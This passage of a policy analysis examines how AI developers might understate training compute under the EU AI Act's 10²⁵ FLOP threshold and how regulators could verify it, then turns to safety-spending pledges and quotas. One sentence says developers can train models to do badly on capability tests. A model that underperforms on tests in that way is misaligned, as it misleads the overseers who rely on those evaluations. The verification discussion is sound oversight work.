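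A margin of 30% of the *true* figure would be wider. It would let a developer report only 70% of that figure, so a run of up to 1.43 × 10²⁵ could pass as below the threshold.

The margin allows for honest uncertainty, so a developer that believes its total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ can't subtract 30% and report 8.4 × 10²⁴. But it can choose its method, and the average gap between methods is larger than the margin. Suppose the architecture formula gives 9.0 × 10²⁴ and the hardware formula gives 1.26 × 10²⁵. A developer that makes only the first calculation may sincerely believe it is below the threshold. The Commission expects it to document its assumptions and uncertainties, but does not require the second calculation.

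Erben and colleagues proposed that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, the square root of their product. In this example it is 1.06 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold. An annex to the same study instead recommends the harmonic mean, which gives 1.05 × 10²⁵. Averaging would not correct an error common to both estimates, but a developer could no longer gain the full difference by picking the lower one.

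The EU system also makes it harder to detect a pattern of low estimates. Economists found relabelling by Chinese companies partly because so many of them reported R&D just above a tax threshold. AI developers don't have to notify the Commission about models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, so the Commission would have to request their figures before it could look for a similar cluster just below that threshold.

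### What counts as training

The European Commission generally expects developers to count all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, including pre-training (the main training run) and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The Commission treats later versions by the same developer as the same model, so a model can cross the threshold months after its release.

Developers must also count the compute they use to generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by an AI model, unless the data are public. This includes compute for data they discard. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find those ten.

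The Commission allows developers to leave out several other activities:

- training a "teacher" model whose outputs a smaller model learns to imitate, a technique called distillation
- training reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning
- failed experiments, and research that helps only by teaching the staff something
- evaluations and searches for dangerous behaviour
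- recalculating intermediate results to save memory

An invented training run shows how much these choices can matter:

| Activity | Compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Counts towards the EU threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.0 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.7 | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, used | 0.2 | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, discarded | 1.8 | Yes |
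| Training the teacher model | 15.0 | No |
| Failed experiments | 3.0 | No |
| Recalculating intermediate results | 2.0 | No |
| Training reward models | 0.2 | No |
| Evaluations | 0.1 | No |
| **Total counted** | **10.7** | |
| **Total used** | **31.0** | |

The developer used 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP but has to count only about a third of it, 1.07 × 10²⁵, which is just over the threshold. Without the discarded data, the total would be 8.9 × 10²⁴ and the developer would not have to notify anyone.

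The developer could also publish all its synthetic data, which would reduce the total to 8.7 × 10²⁴ without changing the model. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public material. The exemption means that two identical models can have different totals.

A developer can use a lot of compute to train a large model (the teacher) and then use that model to make a smaller one (the student) more capable. The student's training compute total will not include the teacher's, which is the largest omission from the calculation. If the Commission did count the teacher's compute, it would have to decide how much to assign to each student. Erben and colleagues also point out that developers often cannot know how much compute was used to train the teacher. For example, the public dataset UltraFeedback drew on 17 models, many from companies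 that had not disclosed their training compute.

For similar reasons, the study recommended excluding the compute used to generate any synthetic data that could be reused to train other models. If that compute counted, a company that made the data itself would have to include it, but a company that bought the same data would not know how much to include. But the preamble to the AI Act includes synthetic data generation in training compute, and the Commission followed the Act. Under the study's rule, the developer in the table would be below the threshold.

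The study would still count the compute used to generate data that depend on the current state of the model being trained. Its example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations, while training on that move took about 10¹¹, so counting only the training step would have left out more than 99% of the compute. A developer using the architecture formula for such a model must add the compute for generating moves separately, but the hardware formula already includes it if the same chips generate the moves and train the model.

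Erben and colleagues would also exempt developers from detailed tracking of minor activities that together use less than 20% of total compute, unless a regulator asks about them. They reason that thresholds usually differ by factors of ten, so a 20% error rarely matters. It does matter to a developer near a threshold. If pre-training takes 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and minor activities take another 1.9 × 10²⁴, leaving out the minor activities lowers the total from just above a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to well below it.

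### From forecast to measurement

Developers must estimate their total compute before they begin pre-training. The Commission reasons that they plan such runs carefully and reserve the chips in advance, so they should know whether they will cross the threshold. If the estimate is above 10²⁵, the two-week notification period begins. Developers whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring their compute use during training and afterwards.

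The figure is therefore a forecast at first and a measurement later. Unlike the cost of a new regulation, it concerns something that the developer's own machines record. Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 200 billion parameters on 4,000 H100 chips, then compares the plan with its logs:

| | Forecast before training | Logs after training |
|---|---|---|
| Days of training | 80 | 84 |
| Average utilisation | 35% | 38% |
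| Compute by the hardware formula | 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.09 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Training tokens | 8.0 trillion | 9.1 trillion |
| Compute by the architecture formula | 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.09 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The developer crossed the threshold because it added 1.1 trillion tokens to the planned 8 trillion. Its chips also performed better than expected, but higher utilisation alone would only have shortened the run. At 38% utilisation, the chips could have processed the planned tokens in 74 days. The extra tokens took another ten.

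The date of that decision matters because the developer had to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its total would pass 10²⁵, which it did on about the 77th day. If the developer had already decided to use 9.1 trillion tokens when it filed its internal estimate, the estimate was false from the start. A dated training plan could show this, much as an internal budget could show that a gas network had expected to spend less than it requested.

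The comparison needs both the token log and the chip logs. Suppose the token log recorded only 8 trillion tokens, while the chip logs recorded 84 days at 38%. About 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations would be missing from the developer's account of the training run. The developer might have repeated some steps after hardware failures, run experiments on the same chips, or done training that it did not report.

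Erben and colleagues recommend that developers record the number and type of chips, the hours and utilisation for each phase of training, the number format, the model's architecture and the number of tokens. They would accept averages instead of a log for every chip, because hardware in a cluster of 100,000 chips fails about every 30 minutes. Such failures need not make a forecast much less accurate. During the training of Llama 3, a chip failed about every three hours, but these failures lowered utilisation by only an estimated 1%.

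A forecast requires training to have a recognisable start and end. The study warns that developers may move towards training models continuously, which would leave no single run to estimate. It suggests that developers notify regulators when they commit to a training programme they expect to cross the threshold within a set period.

### Is compute the right thing to count?

Erben and colleagues favour compute thresholds mainly because developers can estimate compute before a model exists. Developers can test a model's abilities only after training it, and they can train it to do badly on the tests. The study presents data on 231 language models, and those trained with more compute were generally better at predicting the next token. More compute also costs more, so the duties fall mostly on companies that can afford them.

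The study argues that developers can't easily avoid a compute threshold, because using less compute normally produces a weaker model. This is a good reply to the worry that developers will train smaller models to escape the rules, but it doesn't address developers that underreport their compute.

The link between training compute and ability has also weakened. In one experiment the study describes, a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% on a mathematics test after extra training that used about 2% as much compute as its original training. Many recent models do better when they use more compute on each answer. This compute is used after training, so it doesn't count towards the threshold, even though it may give a model the same abilities as a larger one that doesn't use it.

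Developers keep finding ways to achieve the same performance with less compute, so a model just below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold becomes more capable each year, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But the compute used for notable models also grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so more and more models cross a fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it. The study's projections of how many models would exceed it on dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, and the upper figure is far more than any regulator could examine closely.

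Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. Llama 3.1 405B would be well below the new threshold. If training compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, this tenfold increase would offset only 17 to 20 months of growth. Raising the threshold would also change which developers gain from a low estimate. Those with models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP would no longer have a duty to avoid, while those just above 10²⁶ would have a new reason to understate their compute.

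Erben and colleagues also respond to the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who argued in 2024 that neither the 10²⁵ nor the 10²⁶ threshold had a clear scientific basis and that small models often outperform larger ones. They agree that regulators should explain their choice of threshold. But they think a threshold needs only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because the Commission can designate a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous. The Commission would first have to notice that model, though, and its developer would not have had to report its training compute.

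## Checking reported training compute

When a model's training compute crosses 10²⁵ FLOP, its developer notifies the European Commission through EU SEND, an online system for AI Act filings. The Commission then has to decide whether to believe the developer's figure. It can request more documents or appoint experts to examine the model. It could also compare the figure with outside estimates, or with the records of cloud companies and electricity suppliers. Hardware in data centres might one day record what the chips do, but most of it still needs years of development. The later checks in this list rely less on the developer's honesty.

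### What the EU can ask to see

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, prefers to start with talks and has held technical discussions with developers since 2025. Its formal powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and it may use them when talks are not enough, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

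Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can request the technical documentation that developers must keep and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. The documentation has to state the training time and the computing resources used in training, for example as a number of operations. The Commission can therefore obtain a compute figure without waiting for a notification. If it doubts the figure, it can ask for the training plan and the chip logs.

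This power matters most for models just below 10²⁵ FLOP, because the Commission would need their figures to check whether they cluster suspiciously under that threshold. But some of the figures might be missing. According to an Arab48 report on the AI Act's enforcement (2026), some open-source models may be exempt from documentation duties, but not those that pose systemic risk. A developer that estimates that an open model's compute is below the threshold may then also not have to document that estimate.

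Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, ignores a request, or refuses access to a model. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. The Commission has to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. A developer whose reported compute is 25% too low can cite the 30% margin in the Commission's guidelines, so the easiest cases to prove will be those where the developer's own records contradict what it filed.

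The maximum fine deters large companies much more strongly. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €1bn saves €20m by keeping a model out of the systemic-risk rules. It risks a fine of at most €30m, so if the fine is its only loss, the Commission must impose the maximum in two out of three such cases to deter it. A developer with a turnover of €20bn that saves the same amount risks €600m, so a one-in-30 chance of the maximum fine would be enough. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market, which could cost much more than the fine.

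### The first requests

The Commission first used these powers in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because news reports appeared on the 26th.

The requests came in two sets. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the first set asked how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor the use of their models after release. Some developers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. The second set asked more than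 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. According to Mondaq, these companies had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

Officials did not publicly describe any question about the amount of training compute. A Commission spokesman said the questionnaires were mostly about safety and copyright (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). The closest any official came to mentioning compute was a spokesman's remark that the requests covered how companies train their models (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). The questionnaires could still have included a question about compute. Mätzler writes that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their extra duties, and any request for the full technical documentation would include the compute figure.

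In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, and the requests do not mean it has found a violation. Its choice of subjects is understandable, since several AI models had been involved in hacking incidents that summer. But there is no public sign so far that the Commission has tested any developer's compute figure.

### Experts chosen by the Commission

If the documents are insufficient, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The office can also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate its risks, particularly after a warning from the Commission's scientific panel of 60 experts.

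Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission selects the experts, usually through an open call. It has to consider whether a candidate shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI developer, and whether the candidate has had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides. The expert works on the Commission's behalf, whereas the auditors in Gujarat who reported false pollution readings had the firms they audited as clients.

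The Commission may demand that the developer give the experts the source code, the model's weights (the numerical values of its parameters), and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. It may ask for everything the developer's own employees can see. It can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the experts do, so that the developer can't watch the tests and adjust its answers.

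This access is better suited to testing what a model can do than to checking how much compute was used to train it. In the previous section's example of a dense model with 200 billion parameters, experts with the weights can count the parameters exactly. But the count is the same whether the developer trained the model on 8 trillion tokens, which puts it below the threshold, or on 9.1 trillion, which puts it above. To tell the difference, the experts need the training logs. The regulation's list of possible access mentions the machines that host a model but not those used to train it, which may be different. The list is not exhaustive, however, and the Commission can also request the logs as documents.

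The Commission has five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine. Each formal request for information restarts this period, but the total cannot exceed ten years unless a court case has suspended the period. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if the developer's information was incomplete or misleading. These powers are of little use if the logs no longer exist, so developers would need to keep them for at least as long as the Commission can act.

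### Audits in the United States

Congress has not required AI developers to undergo audits, and the White House accord, which includes an external auditor, is voluntary. But Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028.

California's SB 53 relies on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives government bodies some power to verify what developers say. Singer and colleagues conclude that the state will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", including the outside organisations that could do this verification.

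An audit requirement may not catch a false compute figure. If the requirement applies only above a compute threshold, as most of California's duties do, a developer that understates its compute enough to fall below the threshold will not be audited. Auditors may also review safety procedures without recalculating the compute. A legislature could solve both problems by requiring a short audit of the compute figure alone for any developer within, say, a factor of three of the threshold.

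Who selects and pays the auditor also matters. A state could copy the Gujarat trial by charging developers a fee, assigning auditors at random and having a second team repeat some of the auditors' work. But Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many audit firms, whereas only a few companies train the largest models and few outsiders know how to audit them. If a state had five developers and three qualified auditors, random assignment would often pair the same ones again, so the second team's measurements would matter more.

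Independence is also hard to ensure because experts move between regulators, research groups and the companies they study. Of the people who worked on Singer and colleagues' report, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California Office of Emergency Services. Such moves are normal in a small field and don't show that anyone's judgement was biased. But an auditor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to be lenient even without any past connection to it. The EU regulation covers an expert's earlier contracts and requires independence during the appointment, but sets no waiting period before the expert can take a job with a developer.

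### Estimates from public information

Outsiders can estimate training compute without anyone's permission. Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes a database of AI models, uses the same two formulas as the Commission. If a developer has published the number of parameters and training tokens, Epoch multiplies them. Otherwise it looks for the type and number of chips and the length of training, and assumes a typical utilisation. If these are missing too, it can compare the model's test results with those of models whose compute is known. Epoch considers even its most confident estimates accurate only to within about a factor of three.

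An estimate that is accurate only to within a factor of three can't settle a dispute near the threshold. If the estimate is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true figure could be from 6.7 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁵, and a developer that reported 9 × 10²⁴ might be telling the truth. If the estimate is 6 × 10²⁵, that report would be well below the range, and the Commission would have good reason to ask for the logs.

When a developer publishes nothing about a model, analysts can estimate its training compute from the power used by the developer's data centre. Suppose permits and satellite images suggest that a site draws 30 megawatts, and each H100 chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. The site could then power about 21,400 chips, which at 40% utilisation could perform 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. But utilisation might be anywhere from 30% to 50%, and the developer might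 have used only a quarter of the site for this model, so the total could be anywhere from 1.2 × 10²⁵ to 8.2 × 10²⁵. Power use is therefore a better guide to a site's capacity than to the compute used for a particular model.

Researchers at Stanford University found in 2026 that the leading developers no longer publish the inputs outsiders need to calculate training compute. Analysts now have to rely on power use and test results, which makes their estimates weaker where regulators need them most. Test results have also become a less reliable guide, because the link between training compute and ability has weakened.

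Outside estimates are also not fully independent. When Epoch multiplies a developer's published parameter and token counts, it checks the developer's arithmetic but not those counts. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch also helped write Erben and colleagues' study for the Commission, so a mistake in a shared assumption, such as typical utilisation, could affect both the regulator's benchmark and Epoch's estimate.

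### Cloud bills and electricity meters

When a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider has its own records of how many the developer rented, which type they were and for how long. Like the employers who report wages to the Danish tax authority, the provider has its own reasons to keep accurate records. It loses money if it bills for too few hours, and the customer will complain if it bills for too many.

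The cloud bill gives an upper limit on the compute used. In the previous section's example, a developer used 4,000 H100 chips for 84 days. At full speed with 16-bit numbers, the chips could have performed 2.9 × 10²⁵ operations, so the model crossed the threshold if average utilisation was above 35%, which the bill can't show. The cloud provider may also have data on the chips' power use and network traffic, which would help narrow the range.

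If the developer had rented the same chips for only 29 days, the chips could not have reached 10²⁵ operations with 16-bit numbers, even at 100% utilisation. (With 8-bit numbers, their maximum would be twice as high.) The Commission could then dismiss the case without seeing the developer's code, provided it had the bills from every company that rented chips to the developer.

A cloud bill also does not show what the customer did with the chips. The customer could have used the same 84 days to train one large model, train ten small ones, or answer questions from the public. The bill also does not show which operations count towards the threshold and which the developer can leave out, such as those used to train a teacher model. A regulator would need the developer's own record of each job to check that division.

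The cloud provider's interests may not conflict with the developer's. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, as Amazon and Google have in Anthropic, and all three sell computing to the companies they invested in. Having a stake doesn't mean that a provider would falsify a bill, which many employees would see and which also affects its tax and financial accounts. But a regulator should treat an investor's bill as weaker evidence than one from a provider with no stake in the developer.

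When the developer owns the data centre, there is no bill for chip use. Google, for example, trains its models on chips that it designs and runs itself. Its suppliers can still confirm how much equipment it bought, and an electricity company can confirm how much electricity a site used. In the 84-day example, the site would have used about 11,300 megawatt-hours for training if each chip and its supporting equipment drew 1.4 kilowatts. A regulator could compare this with the meter reading to check whether the declared compute is roughly right. But if the site also did other work, only the developer's records would show how it divided the chips' time.

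### What hardware could prove

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how rival states might verify such agreements. It divides the problem into confirming that a party has accurately declared its work and confirming that it has done no large-scale work that it did not declare. Undeclared work could take place in known data centres or in ones the verifier doesn't know about.

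The first part could use records signed by the chips. The manufacturer would give each chip a secret digital key. While the chip worked, it would log traces of its activity and use the key to sign the log. The signature would be a code that depends on both the key and the exact contents of the log. A verifier could check it with a matching public key, and the check would fail if anyone had changed even one number in the log.

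A signed log, unlike an ordinary one, would not depend on the honesty of the developer's staff. But the chip would have to keep its key secret from the company that owns it, and the verifier would have to trust the manufacturer. Some chips already have security features that could support this, but Baker and colleagues describe the technical problems as unsolved and the security challenges as severe. They also warn that owners may need to replace less secure chips.

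### Repeating part of the training

A verifier can also repeat some of the training. During a long run, developers save snapshots of the model at regular intervals. The verifier would choose a few intervals at random, start from the snapshot at the beginning of each, and run the declared code on the declared data. If the declaration is accurate, the result should match the next snapshot, apart from small numerical differences.

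The verifier can keep the cost down by repeating only a random sample of intervals. Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals and the developer's account of 5% of them is false. If the verifier repeats 20 intervals, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one false account, assuming it recognises every false account it checks. Repeating 60 raises the chance to 95% and takes about 6% of the original compute, or roughly $6m for a run that cost $100m.

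Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the verifier needs the developer's code, data and snapshots. These are among the developer's most valuable secrets, so the work has to take place in a data centre that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order" for rival states. A domestic regulator might find it easier, because it could rent or build a secure facility and would have laws to punish anyone who leaked the data. Baker and colleagues also say that developing tests for data and code designed to pass this kind of check is an open problem.

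To find training that the developer left out, the verifier has to account for all the chips' time, because repeating part of the declared training does not reveal omissions.

### Matching the work to the machines

In the third method, the developer keeps a register of every job its chips have done. The verifier confirms a sample of the entries, adds up the declared work and compares the total with what the data centre could have done. If the remaining capacity is too small for a large training run, the developer can't have carried out an undeclared one there.

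The precision a verifier needs depends on the size of the data centre. At 40% utilisation, 20,000 H100 chips can perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 4% of that, so the verifier must account for more than 96% of the capacity to rule out such a run. With 100,000 chips, the run would take 0.8%, and the verifier would need to account for more than 99.2%. This method becomes harder to use as data centres grow, unless regulators raise the threshold too.

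The verifier must also know how efficiently the declared jobs could have run, since that determines how many chip-hours they needed. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem. Power meters could help, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that a verifier could reliably tell from power use alone what the chips were doing if a government was trying to hide it.

Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about limiting the connections between chips. Thousands of chips training a model together have to exchange large amounts of data, whereas a small group can answer users' questions with very little outside communication. In one version, each group of 128 chips would have fast connections within the group but slow ones to the outside. The chips could then serve the public but could not efficiently do a large training run. A verifier could worry less about those chips without seeing any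 code. This would require only small changes to existing technology, along with physical access and monitoring.

All these methods assume that the verifier knows where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart would follow chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because developers may increasingly be able to spread one training run across many sites. The narrow supply chain for AI chips makes them easier to track.

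### How soon could regulators use these methods?

In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed would need years of research and development. They wanted early development of a secure processor that would attach to an AI chip and could compare the chip's memory with the work the developer had declared. They found one version especially promising because engineers could probably design and test it in less than two years and then fit it to chips already in use. On that estimate, a project started immediately would have been due to finish by November 2026, but they did not predict that anyone would start one.

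In 2025, Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to address every problem they identified, but said that many of the technologies had not yet been built or tested under attack. Until there is substantial progress, they expect determined parties to be able to bypass both the features built into chips and the devices attached to them. Their study was a working paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed.

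Both studies assume that the cheater may be a government with large resources and its own intelligence services. An AI company that understates its compute to avoid a reporting duty is a weaker opponent. It has to obey court orders and can't easily keep inspectors out of its buildings. Scher and Thiergart note that physical inspections can often replace technology that isn't ready. A regulator with the legal power could start now by counting chips, installing cameras and comparing job registers with meter readings, although its results would be less precise.

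Whistleblowing by the people who produced a false figure may be the quickest way to uncover it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple enough to start immediately, and the AI Office has already launched a reporting tool for whistleblowers. An engineer can reveal things that chips can't record, such as a meeting where managers agreed to leave a training phase out of the total. But whistleblowing fails if only a few loyal employees know the figure is false, and Baker and colleagues describe its effectiveness as unclear.

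More intrusive checks also carry risks for honest developers. A leak of model weights or training code could cost a company far more than the audit, and might give a dangerous model to people who would misuse it. The EU requires its experts to follow security protocols for this reason. Baker and colleagues also recommend limiting verification to very large amounts of compute, so that it doesn't intrude on ordinary research.

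The costs in this table are rough comparisons, except for the cost of repeating part of the training, which comes from the example above.

| Check | Errors it can catch | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for documents and logs | Arithmetic and definition, and falsehood if the records conflict | Low | EU power in use since August 2026, but not known to have been used for compute |
| Experts chosen by the Commission | Arithmetic, such as a wrong parameter count, and definition if they see the training records | Moderate | EU rules in force since August 2026 |
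| Independent audit of training records | Arithmetic, definition and some omissions | Moderate | Illinois requires independent audits from 2028 |
| Outside estimate | Omission or falsehood, if the gap is about threefold or more | Low | Available, but weaker as developers publish less |
| Cloud bills and electricity meters | Omission or falsehood about chips and hours | Low | Records exist, but are less informative if the developer owns the chips |
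| Whistleblowers and interviews | Omission and falsehood | Low | Available, with uncertain effectiveness |
| Signed records from chips | Arithmetic, omission and falsehood | High, if owners must replace chips | Security problems unsolved in 2025 |
| Repeating part of the training | Falsehood about declared training | About 6% of the original compute, plus a secure data centre | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
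| Matching declared work to capacity | Omission | High | Rough version possible with inspections, precise version needs research |

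## Safety spending and other cost figures of AI developers

Chip logs and electricity meters can help a regulator work out how much computation a developer used, but they don't record what the work was for. To find out how much of that computation went to safety, the regulator has to start from the developer's own classification of its projects. Dollar figures raise a similar problem. A bill that covers only models costing more than $100m to train must define which costs count, and the figures for those costs come from the developer's own accounts.

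### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024, just after OpenAI disbanded the team, *Fortune* reported that the team had never received close to that amount. The magazine cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

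OpenAI wrote in a letter later that year that it was still upholding the commitment. It said the 20% had always been meant for safety efforts across the company. The 2023 announcement, however, had presented the pledge and the new team together. Without a published figure for the compute OpenAI counts toward the pledge, outsiders can't tell whether the company kept it by its own interpretation.

Even an auditor with full access would have had to decide what the pledge meant. Suppose a company does 100 units of computation in the year it makes such a pledge, and the amount triples every year. Over four years it does 4,000 units. If the pledge covers a fifth of the first year's computation, safety research gets 20 units, or 0.5% of the total. If it covers a fifth of the original chips for all four years, safety research gets 80 units, or 2%. A reader who took the pledge to mean a fifth of all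 computation over the four years would expect 800 units, or 20%.

### Quotas for safety and caps on research

Later proposals set a share of a company's resources, so the amount would grow with the company. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The LessWrong post of November 2026 proposes 25%, measured in compute instead of money.

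The choice of unit matters because safety research usually needs less compute than training large models, as Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) notes. Suppose a company's safety teams have 20% of its research staff and 6% of its research compute, and that salaries make up 30% of the research budget and compute the rest. They receive about 10% of the money. A quota in compute would push this company towards large safety experiments, while a quota in money would let it hire more people.

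The AI Futures Project would set its 25% safety minimum as a share of all compute, including the chips that serve customers. The minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies spent it all on capabilities, and rise once the research seemed to be producing safety results. Companies could also meet it by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. A regulator could check donations more easily than internal projects, because a nonprofit would have its own record of the chip time it received and would complain if the company delivered less than it claimed.

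A developer could use the 70% reserved for outside customers for its own research by selling chip time to a friendly company, having that company generate training material, and buying the material back. On paper, the chips would have served a customer. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on anything they keep from customers' use. It would also place auditors inside each company, with the access of a privileged employee, to check that the customers are real.

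How much such limits would slow AI progress depends on how far research relies on compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in AI software is proportional to:

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In Dean and Larsen's illustration, work on capabilities falls from 66% of compute to 20%. With the same labour, progress would slow to (20/66)^0.45, or about 58%, of its previous rate. The AI Futures Project's 5% allowance would reduce it to about 31%. But the group assumes that the safety research would also help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, which raises the figure to about 43%. A cap might slow progress more than these calculations imply, because AI agents now do some of the research labour and need chips to run.

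The weight Tadepalli gives to compute is open to dispute. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's recent acceleration and attributed about 80% of it to AI doing the research. Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50%, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more chips for them. If METR's estimate is closer to the truth, a rule about which models may do research could matter more than one about how many chips they use. As an alternative to its compute minimums, the AI Futures Project suggests letting companies do research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

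Dean and Larsen concede that their basic reporting scheme would not withstand companies that wanted to cheat. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reports a capabilities share of 20% might be using 26%. By Tadepalli's formula, its research would progress about 12% faster than the cap was meant to allow.

### One budget, two definitions

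A hypothetical research budget of $1,000m shows how much the definition of safety can change the result. Interpretability is research into how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour.

| Item | Cost | Safety, narrowly defined? | Safety, broadly defined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and improving models | $800m | No | No |
| Interpretability | $20m | Yes | Yes |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | $30m | Yes | Yes |
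| Other tests of how models behave | $40m | No | Yes |
| Training models to refuse harmful requests | $60m | No | Yes |
| Security against theft of models | $50m | No | Yes |
| **Safety total** | | **$50m (5%)** | **$200m (20%)** |

To reach a quota of 25% without increasing its budget, the developer would have to move $200m into safety under the narrow definition but only $50m under the broad one. If it also spends $1,500m on serving customers and the quota applies to all its spending, the two shares fall to 2% and 8%. The developer could therefore honestly report a safety share anywhere from 2% to 20%, depending on the definition of safety and the spending included in the total.

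Each disputed item also has a commercial purpose. Most customers don't want a product that produces instructions for crimes, so a developer that cared only about sales would still train its models to refuse some requests. It would also protect the models from theft, because a rival could use them. Interpretability research may help engineers make a model more capable. An auditor can confirm from timesheets and chip logs that a developer spent $60m on refusal training, but those records don't show how much it would have spent without a quota. An inspector could at least argue that the office costs Chinese manufacturers relabelled as R&D were not research, but refusal training is both a safety cost and a commercial one.

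A regulator could decide in advance which way to resolve doubtful cases. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than leave some capabilities work outside a cap. They would ignore activities that use little compute, since misclassifying them hardly changes the total. They point out that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. They prefer to exempt "narrow safety activities", but would drop this exemption if it proved too hard to judge which activities qualify. A cap without the exemption would be easier to audit, but safety research would compete with capabilities research for the same limited compute.

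Anthropic used a similar tie-breaking rule for the safety figures it published in September 2026. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week went to safety. For research done by AI itself, the share was 12%. Anthropic called the figures conservative because it had classed work as capabilities work if it advanced safety and capabilities equally. Infobae lists alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people intend), interpretability and evaluations as examples of what the company counted as safety.

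The sample ran from 13 to 20 July, and one week can be unrepresentative even if every project is correctly labelled. Suppose safety research uses six units of compute every week. In a week when the company's research uses 100 units in total, including 60 for a large training run, the safety share is 6%. In a week when that run has finished and nothing has replaced it, the total is 40 units and the share is 15%. A company allowed to choose which week to publish could pick the second. A rule could prevent this by requiring a yearly total or by letting the auditor choose the weeks after they have passed.

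### What outsiders can measure

A count of staff is the oldest substitute for a spending figure. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Her estimate was necessarily rough because job titles don't show how people divide their time. Headcounts also become a worse measure of research effort as AI does more of the work. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, but in August about 30,000 AI agents were running on its main internal research platform at any one time.

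Publications are easier to count. For *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index in January 2026. He had an AI model estimate from each title the probability that the publication was about safety, then fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time. The share had fallen markedly at Anthropic, risen at OpenAI and risen slightly at DeepMind. The 90% confidence intervals for the three companies overlapped or nearly did, so the differences between them are uncertain.

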